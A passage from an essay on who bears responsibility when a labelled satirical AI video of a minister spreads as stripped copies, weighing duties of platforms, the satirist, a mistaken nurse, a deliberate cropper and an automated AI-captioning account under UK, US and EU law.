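In this example, labelling the copies would do more good than improving the original caption. A caption that prevented every mistake among the followers would spare 1,000 people from being misled. Suppose instead that platforms labelled the copies responsible for half of the 2 million uncaptioned views, and that belief among those viewers fell from 25% to 10%, the rate among users who saw the caption. That would spare 150,000 people. The assumed drop is generous because many people overlook platform labels, but even a tenth of the effect would spare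 15,000 people, fifteen times as many as the perfect caption.

Words inside the picture could do as much if they survived on half the copies. Adding them would take the satirist a few seconds and weaken the joke a little. Platforms already count views to decide whom to pay, so they could use the same counts to choose which videos to check. They also earn money from attention to stripped copies, which is another reason to expect more of them than of an individual user.

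Dividing the duty has a drawback for the minister. The maker, the model company and the platforms might all meet their duties, and many people would still believe the video. She would then have no claim against any of them and would have to seek a remedy from the person who posted the copy.

### Three accounts that repost the video

A nurse sees a copy stripped of its context, thinks it is real, downloads it and posts it in a group for hospital staff with the words "Can you believe this?" She knows less than anyone else in the chain, but English libel law could still make her liable. She should have to do little more than delete or correct the post once somebody shows her the original. The platform is in a better position to prevent the mistake, since it can recognise the file before she posts it.

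A follower who understands the satirist's joke crops the words "AI satire" out of the video and posts it as a "leaked announcement". He should bear most of the responsibility, and the satirist who labelled the video none, because the follower knows everything that matters and could have avoided the harm by doing nothing.

Existing law doesn't quite produce this result. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, people can commit the false communications offence by sharing someone else's post, and the internet service that carries the message does not count as its sender. But prosecutors would have to prove that the follower intended harm, and he might have wanted only views and the money they bring. In the United States, Section 230 would probably protect him from liability for everything but his caption. Platforms could close some of this gap without new law by refusing to pay for views of copies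 that people have deliberately stripped.

The last account runs on software that collects popular health videos, has a language model caption each one, and posts 200 a day without human review. The software may not recognise a joke, and even if the model explains satire better, its captions may not be more accurate. In one example from Gupta and colleagues, a prompt about unreliable narrators raised a small model's score for explaining an article's irony from 2 to 5 out of 5, but its score for identifying the target fell from 3 to 1 because it described an invented character as a real influencer.

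The operator never watched the videos, so cannot claim that they seemed genuine, but can plead ignorance under the British offence. That offence covers people who cause a message to be sent, but only if they know that the information is false. An operator who never checks is therefore safer than one who does, which discourages checking. Operators of automated accounts who choose to post without checking should be responsible for corrections and lost payments, but that choice alone should not make them criminally liable.

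EU law helps a little. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) reports that AI agents interacting with people must disclose that they are artificial and whom they act for. A stream of reposts may not count as interaction, though. If the operator runs the account professionally, unreviewed AI-written captions on health policy would probably need a disclosure, but the video, which somebody else made, would not.

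The operator's easiest fix is to have the software use the platform's repost function, which keeps the original caption, instead of downloading and re-uploading the video. If the video comes from another platform, the software can copy the original account's name and caption into the new post, and skip any video whose source it cannot find.
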